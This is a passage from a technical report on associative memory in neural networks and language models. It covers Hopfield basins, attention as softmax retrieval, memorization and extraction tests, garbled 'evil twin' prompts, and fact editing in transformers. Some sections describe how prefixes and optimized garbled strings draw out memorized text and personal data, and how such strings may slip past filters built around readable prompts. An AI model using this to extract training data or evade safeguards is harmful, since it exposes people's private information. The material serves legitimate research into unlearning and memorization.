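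Steering is the more serious threat. As in the classical network, a state halfway between two random patterns can't reliably lead to both. No choice of n can therefore guarantee recovery from every cue with more than about 25 percent damage, although most cues with 35 percent damage may still lead to the right pattern.

Recall also fails more often when patterns resemble each other. Gaikwad took random patterns for a network of 500 units and made a third of them partial copies of the first, copying each unit with a probability of 25 percent. At a load of 0.01 and with 20 percent damage to the cue, recall succeeded in every run with the random patterns and in none with the related ones. With 100 small photographs as patterns, recall succeeded 53 percent of the time at both 10 and 30 percent damage. A better cue didn't help, presumably because many of the photographs were no longer stable memories.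 Text is full of related items, so the figures for random patterns are a poor guide to how much text a network could hold.

### Exponential memories

The extreme case replaces the power with an exponential function. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (Lucibello and Mézard, 2023) analyzes a version whose states and patterns are lists of real numbers. The signal and the total crosstalk are both exponentially large in N, and in a big network the larger one makes the other negligible. If the signal is larger, a single update recovers the memory.

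The size of the basin depends on the number of patterns p and on a constant β that sets how heavily the network weights the best match over the others. If p = e^(cN) and all the patterns and the cue have the same length, as in one of the cases that Lucibello and Mézard treat, then for large β the overlap between the cue and its memory has to exceed √(1 − e^(−2c)). This threshold is 0.14 for c = 0.01, 0.43 for c = 0.1 and 0.80 for c = 0.5.

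With fewer patterns, the basins become very large. If p grows only as a power of N, the required overlap is √(2 ln p/N), or 0.053 for a million patterns in 10,000 dimensions. This is about the largest overlap expected by chance between the cue and any of a million random patterns, so the cue works as long as its target is the nearest pattern.

This helps to settle an apparent disagreement about the exponential memory with units of +1 and −1. Krotov and colleagues say it has large basins, but Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) note in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that the basins shrink to nothing at the full capacity of 2^(N/2). Both can be right, since the memory can have large basins well below capacity and still lose them at the limit. Lucibello and Mézard's results hold for random starting points and leave the problem of worst-case cues open.

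### Cues and targets in separate layers

In all these networks the cue is a damaged copy of the memory, but a prompt usually isn't a damaged copy of its answer. A network that links one pattern to a different one is a closer comparison. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of L layers with N units each, where some layers hold the cue and another holds the target. The number of associations they can store grows like e^(1.35N) with two layers and e^(2.08N) with three.

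Larger basins reduce capacity. On the more pessimistic of the paper's two estimates, a two-layer network that must tolerate 10 percent damage in each layer can hold only about e^(0.63N) associations. Adding layers raises the capacity but also raises the overlap required of a cue. For three layers, the two estimates of that overlap are 0.40 and 0.81, and a simulation with 30 units per layer and 35,000 associations found the transition near 0.47. The optimistic estimate, 0.40, averages over all possible damage, including rare cases that are easy to repair. Such cases are not so rare with 30 units per layer, so the transition in a much larger network might be closer to the pessimistic 0.81.

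Agliari and colleagues also show that a target can be in the network with no stored cue leading to it. Its basin is then empty, though it still adds crosstalk. Under this report's definition, such a target counts as removed because nothing can retrieve it. A developer could remove a target this way by deleting every association that leads to it, but would have to find them all. In one of the paper's datasets, which pairs immune-cell receptors with the molecules they recognize, a single target had up to 146 cues, and targets with more cues generally had deeper basins.

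Deleting the known associations might not be enough, because a network can also respond correctly to cues it never stored. When Agliari and colleagues stored users' requests with the intent behind each one, the network assigned 58 percent of new requests to the right intent. For receptors the figure was 11 percent. How well retrieval works for new cues seems to depend mainly on how the data are turned into patterns.

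### From the softmax update to attention

Ramsauer and colleagues gave the exponential memory an update rule that almost exactly matches attention. Let s be the current state and ξ(k) the whole of pattern k, both lists of d real numbers. Their dot product ξ(k)·s multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The energy, apart from a constant, is

E(s) = −(1/β) ln[ exp(β ξ(1)·s) + … + exp(β ξ(p)·s) ] + ½ s·s

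The first term is low when the state matches some pattern well, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit.

The first term is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, so its tangent at any point never lies below it. Replace the first term by its tangent at the current state. This gives a simpler function that equals the energy at the current state and is nowhere lower than it. The simpler function has its minimum at

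s(new) = a₁ξ(1) + a₂ξ(2) + … + aₚξ(p)

with the weights

aₖ = exp(β ξ(k)·s) / [ exp(β ξ(1)·s) + … + exp(β ξ(p)·s) ]

Moving to that minimum cannot raise the energy, because the true energy there is at most the value of the simpler function. The weights are given by the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

Suppose three patterns have dot products of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 with the cue. With β = 1 the weights are 0.48, 0.29 and 0.24, and the new state is a blend of all three. With β = 10 they are 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001, so the network returns the first pattern almost unchanged. ml-jku's *hopfield layers*, a blog post that explains the paper, shows the same effect with pictures. At β = 8 the network recovers a single image, and at β = 0.5 it returns several superimposed. The softmax always leaves a trace of the other patterns. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*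 (2024) makes this point and describes alternatives that retrieve the stored pattern exactly.

Attention performs the same calculation. The query plays the part of the state, the keys are the stored patterns, and β is 1/√d, where d is the length of a key. The softmax of the dot products gives the attention weights. There are three differences, though, and they limit what the match implies:

- A transformer averages the values, which it computes separately from the keys. In the memory, the network averages the stored patterns themselves, and Ramsauer and colleagues obtain values only by multiplying that average by a further matrix.
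- A transformer adds the result to the residual stream, while the memory replaces its old state.
- A transformer takes one step and then moves to a new layer with new keys, so nothing guarantees that it settles in an attractor.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update can be enough for retrieval, because the error after it is exponentially small if the target is well separated from the other patterns. Their guaranteed capacity is also exponential in d, but it can still be small. In their worked example with 75 dimensions, the formula guarantees only about 11 patterns, though the true capacity may be far higher. Attention can therefore retrieve a single pattern, but it usually does not. In the trained transformers they examined, the attention heads (the separate copies of attention within a layer) mostly averaged over many patterns in the early layers and over smaller groups in later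 ones.

*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) extends the match by deriving attention as a limiting case of a broader family of associative memories. It uses that family to design a layer that passes attention scores to the next layer.

### What attention retrieves from

The patterns in this memory are the keys, which a transformer computes from the prompt, so they change with every prompt. If a prompt contains the sentence "The door code is 4471" and later a question about the code, attention can retrieve the code by matching the question to a key computed from that sentence. If the prompt doesn't contain the sentence, that key doesn't exist.

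The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", by contrast, does not contain the word "Paris", so the model has to get the answer from its trained weights. The weights shape attention by determining the queries, keys and values, but the equivalence does not show that a fact learned in training is one of the stored patterns, or that it has a basin. The equivalence therefore does not directly support the first premise of the argument against patching, that the weights still hold the item. Ramsauer and colleagues designed layers whose stored patterns are trained weights, but these are additions to the standard transformer. Whether MLP layers work in a similar way is a separate empirical question.

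### Deleting a row or suppressing a cue

The exponential memory stores each pattern as a separate row in a list, without mixing the patterns into shared weights. Deleting a row sets its softmax weight to zero for every cue. In the example with β = 10, deleting the first pattern raises the other two weights from 0.007 and 0.001 to 0.88 and 0.12, because the weights must add up to one. The network then returns mostly the second-best match, so if that match is a near-copy of the deleted pattern, the output changes little.

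In a transformer, deleting a row would mean removing the sentence with the door code from the prompt. This has to happen before the model processes the text that follows, because attention may otherwise copy the code to later positions.

Erasing a memory by subtracting known cues from the weights takes more cues in a dense memory than in a classical one. In the classical network, about five cues were enough, because each one lowered the memory's signal by the square of its overlap, 0.44². In a dense memory with power n, each cue lowers the signal by only 0.44ⁿ. By the same rough estimate, the developer needs about 12 cues for n = 3, 27 for n = 4 and 3,700 for n = 10. The sharper response that keeps memories from disturbing each other also keeps a patch for one cue from affecting the others. This makes the third premise, that each patch covers only a small part of the cues, much more plausible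 for a dense memory than for a classical one.

Deletion is this easy only because each pattern has its own row. Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, describe a network whose memories share hidden units. One layer of visible units represents the pattern, and each memory activates a combination of units in a hidden layer. With only 50 hidden units, the network stored 60,000 images of handwritten digits as 57,913 distinct stable states. No hidden unit belongs to a single image, so a developer could not remove just one image by deleting a unit, because that would alter every other image that uses it.

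## Memorized text: how damaged a cue can be and still work

In the small networks, researchers could flip some units of a known pattern and check whether the network restored it. A language model has no list of stored patterns, but researchers can run a similar test by damaging a passage from the training data and checking whether the model restores it. The test suits language diffusion models best because they repair a whole passage over many rounds, much as a Hopfield network updates its state.

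### Restoring a corrupted passage

The type of model in question is a uniform-state diffusion model. In training it receives passages with different amounts of damage, set by a number t between 0 and 1. Each token keeps its value with probability α, and otherwise a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary takes its place. As t rises from 0 to 1, α falls from about 1 to about 0. The model, a transformer, has to predict the original token at every position. Nothing marks the wrong tokens, so it has to assess the correct ones too. (Other diffusion models use a mask symbol, which shows where the gaps are.)

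Restoration runs this process backwards. At each step, the model uses the whole current sequence to compute, for every position, the probability that each vocabulary token is the original. The sampler combines these predictions with the current tokens and a little remaining noise, and draws a slightly less damaged sequence. This repeats until t is close to 0. A token can change several times during restoration.

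### Basins without an energy function

The proof that a Hopfield network settles requires symmetric weights, and a transformer has no such symmetry and generally no energy function. Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, argue that training can create basins anyway. They start with a network of units that take the values +1 and −1, in which the weight from j to i may differ from the weight from i to j. If fᵢ is the weighted total that unit i receives from the others, the network gives the unit its correct value xᵢ with probability

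P(xᵢ | the other units) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Mᵢ)), where Mᵢ = xᵢfᵢ

Mᵢ is the margin. It is positive if the other units push unit i the right way, and it grows with the strength of the push. Training on conditional likelihood means adjusting the weights so that these probabilities, multiplied over all units and all examples, become as large as possible. Each example then changes the weight between two units in proportion to

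xᵢxⱼ (1 − tanh Mᵢ)

The first part, xᵢxⱼ, is the Hebbian rule again. The part in brackets equals 1 at a margin of 0, 0.24 at a margin of 1 and 0.005 at a margin of 3, so the examples with the narrowest margins have most of the influence. It never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margins even after every unit is correct. The extra width gives the pattern a basin, because a pattern with tiny margins is stable only if no unit is changed, while one with wide margins can survive a number of wrong units.

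Wide margins are harder to achieve when the network stores more patterns. By the paper's rough estimate, the widest possible margins protect against about 27 percent random damage when there are half as many patterns as units, but only about 6 percent when there are as many patterns as units. In simulations with 250 units, the basins were larger than expected from the margins reached in training.

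The derivation doesn't cover real language models, which are far from linear and have additional terms in their training objective. Pham and colleagues suspect that these terms enlarge the basins, but they leave the question to future work. They therefore rely mostly on an experiment to justify calling a language diffusion model an associative memory.

### The token-recovery experiment

They trained 162 models on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard collection of English text, with 54 models at each of three sizes (about 24, 135 and 384 million parameters). The training data ranged from one ten-thousandth of the collection to all of it. For each model, they took 5,000 passages from its training data and 5,000 from a test set it had not been trained on, each up to 128 tokens long, and corrupted them to different degrees.

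The experiment had two versions. In the first, corruption ranged from 10 to 100 percent of the tokens, and the model always chose the most probable token, which imitates a Hopfield network without randomness. The score counted all tokens, damaged or not. The second version used normal random sampling, and the score was the share of corrupted tokens that returned to their original values.

When trained on little data, the models restored damaged training passages perfectly but failed to restore test passages. They even changed intact test tokens. One 24-million-parameter model trained on 0.07 percent of the data changed every token of a lightly damaged test passage. With more data, the models recovered training passages less well and test passages better, until the two recovery rates were the same. The largest models needed considerably more data to reach this point.

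When the models failed to recover a word after the transition, the word they produced instead usually fitted the passage in grammar and meaning, so the score counts many acceptable repairs as failures. The models' predictions for the tokens they restored correctly were nearly certain, and some tokens stayed this stable even with the full training set. Pham and colleagues suggest that these stable tokens are function words, common idioms and other rigid parts of the language.

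The researchers admit that a high recovery rate doesn't prove an unseen passage has a basin, since the model might simply be good at predicting the missing words. They keep the term "basin" because the process returns close to the original passage rather than to an unrelated one. They picture the attractor as flat, with room to move between equivalent ways of saying the same thing, but this remains a conjecture on the evidence so far. The experiment also starts every run near the target, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce the passage from pure noise or how often users would get it.

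### Why training and test passages become alike

A model of fixed size can store a few passages with wide margins. As the number grows, the passages interfere with each other in the shared weights and each margin narrows, as in the small network. If the passages were random strings, the margins would keep narrowing until recall failed. But sentences share grammar, phrases and subject matter, and these shared patterns add up in the weights, as they did for the archetypes in the Hopfield network. Unseen sentences follow the same patterns, so as the model trains on more passages, its weights increasingly support unseen sentences too.

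The models trained on the most data restored unseen passages as well as trained ones. If someone tried to hide a passage by deleting it from the training data and retraining such a model, the deletion would, on average, hardly change how well the model repairs that passage.

However, the average hides the fact that some tokens are easier to restore than others. In the sentence "The committee will meet on Tuesday at 4471 Elm Street", a model could restore "will" or "on" from its general knowledge of English, but it could restore the house number only if it had learned the number or the cue still contained it. Deleting the training document should therefore work better for an address or a phone number than for instructions that follow from widely known facts. The experiment did not test such cases. Its largest model was tiny by current standards, and Pham and colleagues say that studying factual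 recall would require much larger models.

### Basin volumes in image models

Researchers can estimate how large the basins are for images. In the thesis that also contains the text experiment, Pham trained diffusion models on four image collections, with training sets ranging from two images to the full collection, and sorted the generated images into three types. A memorized image is a near-copy of a training image. A spurious image appears repeatedly in the model's output but not in the training set. A generalized image has no close match in either.

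To measure a basin, Pham made 20 noisy copies of an image, let the model clean them up, and repeated this with more noise until fewer than 80 percent of the copies returned to the original. Pham then used the distance between the image and its most distorted recoverable copy as the radius of a sphere, and took the sphere's volume as the volume of the basin.

Memorized images had the largest basins, followed by spurious images, and the basins of generalized images had almost no volume. As the training set grew, the basins of memorized images shrank towards the size of the spurious images' basins.

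The ranking of the three types is more informative than these volumes. A small color photograph from CIFAR-10, one of the four collections, consists of 3,072 numbers, so a radius 10 percent larger gives a volume about 10¹²⁷ times larger. The basins are also unlikely to be spheres.

The spurious images are the clearest case of stable content that nobody stored. A model trained on pictures of clothing repeatedly produced a shirt with one sleeve, though the shirts in the collection had either two sleeves or none. With CIFAR-10, spurious images were most common when the training set had around 5,900 images, and they then made up about 4 percent of the output.

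Pham's method uses random noise, whereas *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) defines a basin by the worst case. A partly finished image is in a memorization basin if the model will still produce a memorized image however it is nudged at each remaining step, as long as every nudge is below a fixed size. In a model trained on 4,096 photographs of faces, deliberately chosen nudges gradually stopped being able to redirect the process partway through generation, so an intervention of limited strength has to come early.

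### Shortening the prefix and adding other text

To test whether an ordinary left-to-right model has memorized a training passage, researchers usually give it the beginning of the passage, called the prefix, and compute the probability that it continues with the exact original words.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, ran this test on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using about 50,000 random web passages. The prefixes were 32, 64 or 128 tokens long, and the target was always the next 32 tokens. They counted a passage as exposed if the probability of the target exceeded e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million. This is a low bar, since a passage right at the threshold would take about six million attempts to have an even chance of appearing.

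They then repeated the test with another document in front of the prefix, as happens when a chatbot looks up material before answering. The table shows the effect of a document on a related subject. The last two columns are derived from the overlaps that Satvaty and colleagues report.

| Model | Prefix length | Exposed by prefix alone | Of these, still exposed after the document | Newly exposed |
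|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 88 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 384 | 361 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 635 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 65 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 325 | 293 | 24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 560 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 37 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 64 | 285 | 268 | 11 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 555 | 12 |

Prefix length matters most. Shortening the prefix from 128 tokens to 32 cuts the number of exposed passages by 82 to 92 percent, though these counts describe whole samples and don't follow a single passage as its prefix gets shorter. Longer prefixes are also more robust to the added document. Adding the document stopped Llama from producing about a quarter of the passages it had produced from 32 tokens, but fewer than 4 percent of those it had produced from 128.

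Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context hides passages more often than it reveals them. That holds for most of the short prefixes, but with 128-token prefixes, the related document revealed more passages than it hid in two of the three models. A developer who tested only bare prefixes would miss the passages that context reveals.

The probability can change enormously for a single passage. When Llama received the opening lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", it continued correctly with a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. When the same lines followed a forum question about a word for people who love silence, the probability was about 1 in 7,000, or 250,000 times higher. The probability for some standard text from a business directory fell from 6 percent to practically zero when it followed a question about statistics. Satvaty and colleagues picked these examples because the shifts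 were large. Passages far from the threshold almost never crossed it.

Changing the format had a larger effect than any of the documents. Chatbots wrap each message in a template that marks who is speaking, so the model has to produce the rest of the passage as a reply rather than as a continuation. The template lowered recall substantially in all three models at every prefix length. The weights were the same with and without it, so this is a clear case of suppression. The suppression is also very broad, because one change of format weakened a great many cues at once, but anyone who controls the input format can undo it by removing the template.

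### What longer prefixes can and can't do

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) also reports a strong correlation between prefix length and verbatim repetition of personal information in the Pythia family of models. Recall can be partial. With prefixes of 80 tokens, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced about 3 percent of phone numbers in full but got the area code right in about 20 percent of cases.

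A longer prompt helps less when the target is a common phrase. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) compares the probability of a text after a given prompt with its probability in general. Longer prompts revealed more memorized continuations of 50 tokens, but they made less difference for four-token names such as "United States of America". Many prompts lead to such a name, so the specific prompt matters little. A famous phrase therefore probably has a far larger cue set than an obscure paragraph, which the model may produce only when given its opening words.

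A longer prefix doesn't help if the model never learned the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) stresses that a long prefix can't make a model produce arbitrary text. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tests a training method meant to prevent verbatim recall. After 256 exposures to the same books, the models' continuations resembled the originals no more than unrelated text would, whether the prefix had 50 tokens or 1,000. The first premise of the argument against patching might fail here, although a test with exact prefixes can't rule out that other cues would recover the text.

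These tests shorten the prefix or put something in front of it, but none changes its wording, so they don't show how many words one could replace or paraphrase before recall fails. The closest evidence comes from research on ordinary prompts.

### Garbled strings that work like normal prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that affect a model the same way a normal prompt does. They collected 100 answers to the prompt and looked for another string that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured the distance between two prompts as the average difference in an answer's log probability. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the prompts have identical effects.

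For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of word fragments in which "of stars" is about the only readable part. Its distance from the original prompt was 4.4. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the answers, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a distance of 16.3. These distances mean that a typical answer to the original prompt was about 80 times less probable after the garbled string and 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. Across 100 prompts, the best strings were closer to the original than GPT-4's version more than 90 percent of the time.

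This suggests that a paraphrase can be a poor cue for an exact text even when it is a good cue for the same information. However, the comparison somewhat favors the search over GPT-4, because the search optimized the quantity that the distance measures.

Many of the garbled strings also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues took 100 strings found with one small model and tested them on others. GPT-4 rated the answers, giving its top rating to 75 from Gemini Pro and 62 from GPT-4 itself, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. These models are all old now, but strings that relied only on the quirks of one model's weights would be unlikely to transfer this well.

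In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested how much such strings could be changed without affecting the output. They used 208 strings of ten tokens, each of which made a Pythia model produce exactly the same words as a normal prompt. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without any effect. They then replaced each remaining token in turn with each of 10,000 common ones. An average of about 300 replacements per token, or 3 percent, left the output unchanged, but the median was only 15. Some tokens were fillers that almost any other token could replace, while others were keywords that only closely related words could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token could almost never be replaced.

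A Hopfield memory well below capacity, by contrast, tolerates the loss of nearly any single unit. A garbled string tolerates changes much less evenly, but many variants of it might still work. If seven of its tokens each had 15 substitutes that could be combined freely, about 270 million strings would give the same output. Rakotonirina and colleagues changed only one token at a time, so nobody knows how many of the combinations would work.

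Rakotonirina and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that such strings can also bring out memorized passages. But a successful string doesn't always prove that the model had stored the text. Their strings were ten tokens long and the outputs averaged about eight, so a string could in principle carry most of the information itself. In the extreme case, almost any model will produce a phone number if the prompt contains the number and asks the model to repeat it. A cue is good evidence of storage only if it contains much less information than the item it retrieves.

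A normal prompt and a garbled one that produces the same output have little text in common, and a filter built around one would probably miss the other. Judged by its text, a cue set looks like many scattered regions, but these might lie closer together inside the model. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the last token of a garbled string usually leads into the output as naturally as in normal text, and they think the strings exploit the way models process language in general. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) suggests otherwise, with evidence that machine-generated prompts activate partly different units from normal ones, some of them across several tasks. If the two kinds of prompt share a route through the model, changing the weights along that route could block both; otherwise, a patch trained only on readable prompts may leave the garbled ones working.

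## Facts in transformers: the evidence for and against associative storage

A memorized passage has one correct wording, but people can ask for a fact in many ways. A model that knows where the Eiffel Tower is should produce "Paris" after a question, an unfinished sentence or a quiz clue, so a fact's cue set ought to be much larger than a passage's. Whether it is depends on how the model stores and retrieves the fact.

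Researchers who call transformers associative memories can mean different things. They may mean that the weights store associations, such as the one between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, or that similar cues retrieve the same item. Or they may make the stronger claim that the model has basins, so that a disturbed internal state returns to its earlier course. The argument against patching prompts depends on stored associations and large sets of cues that retrieve the same item. It doesn't depend on basins, though they would help explain why the sets are large.

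### One fact on its way through the model

In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the tower's name takes up several tokens. On the usual account, attention first combines them at the name's last token, so that the vector there represents the whole name. MLP layers in the middle of the model then add what the weights associate with the tower, including its city. Meanwhile, the final position receives information from the rest of the prompt indicating that a city's name should follow. Attention in later layers moves the information about the city from the name's last token to the final position, and "Paris" becomes the most probable next token.

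This account grew out of several papers from 2021 to 2023, which Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, summarize before they propose an alternative. It began with a new reading of the MLP formula. Leaving out the constants, an MLP with m hidden units computes

MLP(x) = σ(k₁·x)v₁ + σ(k₂·x)v₂ + … + σ(kₘ·x)vₘ

where kᵢ is a row of the first table of weights and vᵢ is a column of the second. Each hidden unit compares the incoming vector x with its key kᵢ and adds its value vᵢ in proportion to the match. Geva and colleagues, who proposed this reading in 2021, found that many keys respond to recognizable patterns in text and that values in the upper layers favor particular next words. The formula resembles the softmax memory that attention implements, except that the keys here are trained weights. An MLP can therefore hold a fact that the prompt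 doesn't mention.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for where the fact enters. The method runs the model three times. The first run uses the normal prompt and records the internal vectors. The second adds enough noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" to make "Paris" improbable. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one recorded vector at one layer and position. If "Paris" becomes probable again, that vector carried the information. MLP layers in the middle of the model had their strongest effect at the last token of the subject, as the account predicts.

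But tracing shows where information passes, and the weights that supply it may be elsewhere. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that tracing results are almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change a fact.

### A memory made of outer products

A memory that gives each fact its own hidden unit uses its weights inefficiently, as Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLPs are Hebbians*. The alternative is to spread all the facts over one table of weights:

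W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. This is the Hebbian rule again, but with a different vector for the cue and the target. When a query q arrives, the memory returns

Wq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + … + (kₙ·q)vₙ

which is a mixture of all the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

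A memory with three facts is enough to show retrieval and interference. Suppose the keys are

- Eiffel Tower: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
- Colosseum: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5)
- Big Ben: (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5)

and the values for Paris, Rome and London have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The Eiffel Tower's key then gives Paris a score of 1, Rome 0.5 and London 0. Rome's 0.5 is crosstalk, which arises because the keys for the two monuments overlap. A reworded prompt might produce a slightly different query, say (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1). Paris still wins, but only by 0.8 to 0.7.

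Suppose we want the model to place the tower in London. The simplest edit adds one outer product, the London value minus the Paris value, times the tower's key. Meng and colleagues' method, rank-one editing, also adds one outer product, but it replaces the tower's key with a vector that disturbs other associations as little as possible. They calculated this vector from the keys the layer receives on ordinary text. In this example, a suitable vector is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), which is at right angles to the keys for the Colosseum and Big Ben. Each cell of the table gives the scores for Paris, Rome and London, in that order.

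| Query | Original memory | Simple edit | Protected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Eiffel Tower, reworded | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0.7, 1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Colosseum | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Big Ben | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

The simple edit damages an unrelated fact, because Rome and London now tie for the Colosseum. The protected edit avoids this, but it also has less effect on the reworded query, where London only just beats Rome. (In a real model the values overlap too, which adds more crosstalk.)

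### How far an edit carries

Meng and colleagues' edits usually carried over to paraphrases of the edited sentence, so a rank-one edit covers far more cues than a filter on a single prompt. It still covers much less than a person would infer from the new fact. Ma and colleagues reported in 2023 that edited models mostly fail on reversed questions, which go from the new answer back to the subject. A simple explanation is that the edit adds an outer product, vkᵀ, which returns v when the query resembles k but almost nothing when the query is v, because v and k are normally nearly orthogonal. A reversed question needs a separate term, kvᵀ, which the edit doesn't add.

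Questions that take several steps are even harder for edited models. If an edit moves the tower to London, the model should also answer that the currency of the country where it stands is the pound. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that models that repeat an edited fact correctly mostly fail on such questions. Either the model doesn't combine the new fact with others it has learned, or it learned the answer to the longer question as a separate association that the edit didn't change.

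The number of edits also matters. In the transformers that Garcia and colleagues tested, earlier editing methods fell to about 30 percent when changing a tenth of the stored facts, on a score that rewards correct changes and penalizes side effects. Replacing the whole MLP with a new one built to store the revised facts worked almost perfectly. This removes a fact if the new MLP leaves it out and nothing else in the model stores it. But it requires a complete list of what the MLP should store, which nobody has for a commercial language model.

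### How many facts fit

As in a Hopfield network, crosstalk limits how many associations the weights can hold. Suppose a table of d × d weights stores n associations between random vectors, and every correct target has to score higher than all the other n − 1. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove that the limit for large d is

d² = 2n ln n

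A rough argument gives the formula. The correct target scores about 1. Each competitor's score is random, with a standard deviation of about √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times that standard deviation. Retrieval fails when this largest score reaches 1, so setting it equal to 1 gives the formula.

With d = 1,000, the best possible table of a million weights could hold at most about 46,500 associations. For the plain sum of outer products, the proof guarantees success only up to about 13,200. A Hopfield network with 1,000 units has a weight table of the same size and holds about 138 patterns. Its task is much harder, though, because it has to reproduce all 1,000 units of each pattern, while this memory only has to pick the right item from a list.

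Past the limit, the memory degrades gradually. A second formula in the same paper implies that a table with d = 1,000 could hold about 123,000 associations and still rank nearly every correct target in the top 1 percent of the list. A fact ranked high but not first would look forgotten, because the memory would return something else. A query with an additional hint might still bring the fact to the top, so even in a memory this simple, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the fact was removed.

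Garcia and colleagues extend the theory from linear tables to MLPs. They build MLPs from a formula, without training, and prove that the number of facts these MLPs can store grows as W/ln W, almost in proportion to the number of weights W. The capacity of trained language models appears to grow the same way. Garcia and colleagues' best construction needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than an earlier one to store the same number of facts.

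They also prove that any MLP is exactly equivalent to a Hebbian memory once the activity of its hidden units is rescaled. The equivalence holds for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, including inputs the model never learned from, so it is a valid way to describe an MLP but doesn't establish which facts a trained MLP stores.

Their experiment with noisy queries is more informative. They put a fact-storing MLP behind an attention layer that had to find one relevant token among many irrelevant ones. A fact's margin is the amount by which the correct value outscores its closest rival. Once all the margins were positive, the MLP answered correctly for every exact key. The complete transformer remained unreliable until the margins were well above zero, because attention delivered slightly wrong queries. So for a transformer to use a fact in varied contexts, the MLP has to retrieve it even when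 the query is slightly wrong.

These constructions show how much weights can store, but training may not find such efficient solutions. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the first few training steps of a one-layer transformer that must pick out one informative token and recall its label. When the prompt is long and mostly irrelevant, the transformer needs either larger vectors or more training examples than the storage limit alone would require.

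Experiments have also tested which weights learn new facts most easily. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) taught the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-3B to link 1,600 invented identifiers to five-digit codes, using small sets of added weights in different parts of the model. Training took about 8,300 steps when the added weights were in the MLP layers, and about 30,600 when they could change only the queries and keys of attention. Both versions eventually recalled the codes, so new facts are easiest to store in MLP layers but can also be stored elsewhere.

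### Facts in the geometry of embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues question the assumption that the MLP holds the facts. A transformer learns its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, so training can store a subject's attributes in the subject's own vector. The outer-product account instead treats the vectors for the tower and for Paris as arbitrary labels, linked only by the MLP or attention weights.

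Suppose each of N people has R attributes, such as a birthplace, an occupation and a native language. In the paper's construction, a person's embedding consists of R blocks, one for each attribute. A small MLP lets through only the block for the attribute in the question. The MLP stores no information about any particular person, so the same MLP works for everyone.

Vectors of length 6R log N + 1 are long enough for this. For a million people with 10 attributes each, that is about 1,200 numbers per person, using log base 2. A million such embeddings contain 1.2 billion numbers, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is about the same as before. The construction moves the facts into a lookup table of embeddings that the model needs anyway.

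Their experiments suggest that ordinary training finds similar solutions. They trained one-layer transformers on artificial facts and found that each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes. They then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded a completely different set of facts. The MLP retrieved the new facts without further training, which it could not have done if it had stored the old associations itself.

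It is less clear how far the result applies to large language models. The experiments used single-token subjects, but "Eiffel Tower" spans several tokens, so no token embedding is specific to the tower. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in such cases the structured vector may form in intermediate layers. That would make the two accounts more compatible, since middle MLP layers could use stored associations to build a vector containing the tower's attributes, and later layers could select the one needed to complete the prompt.

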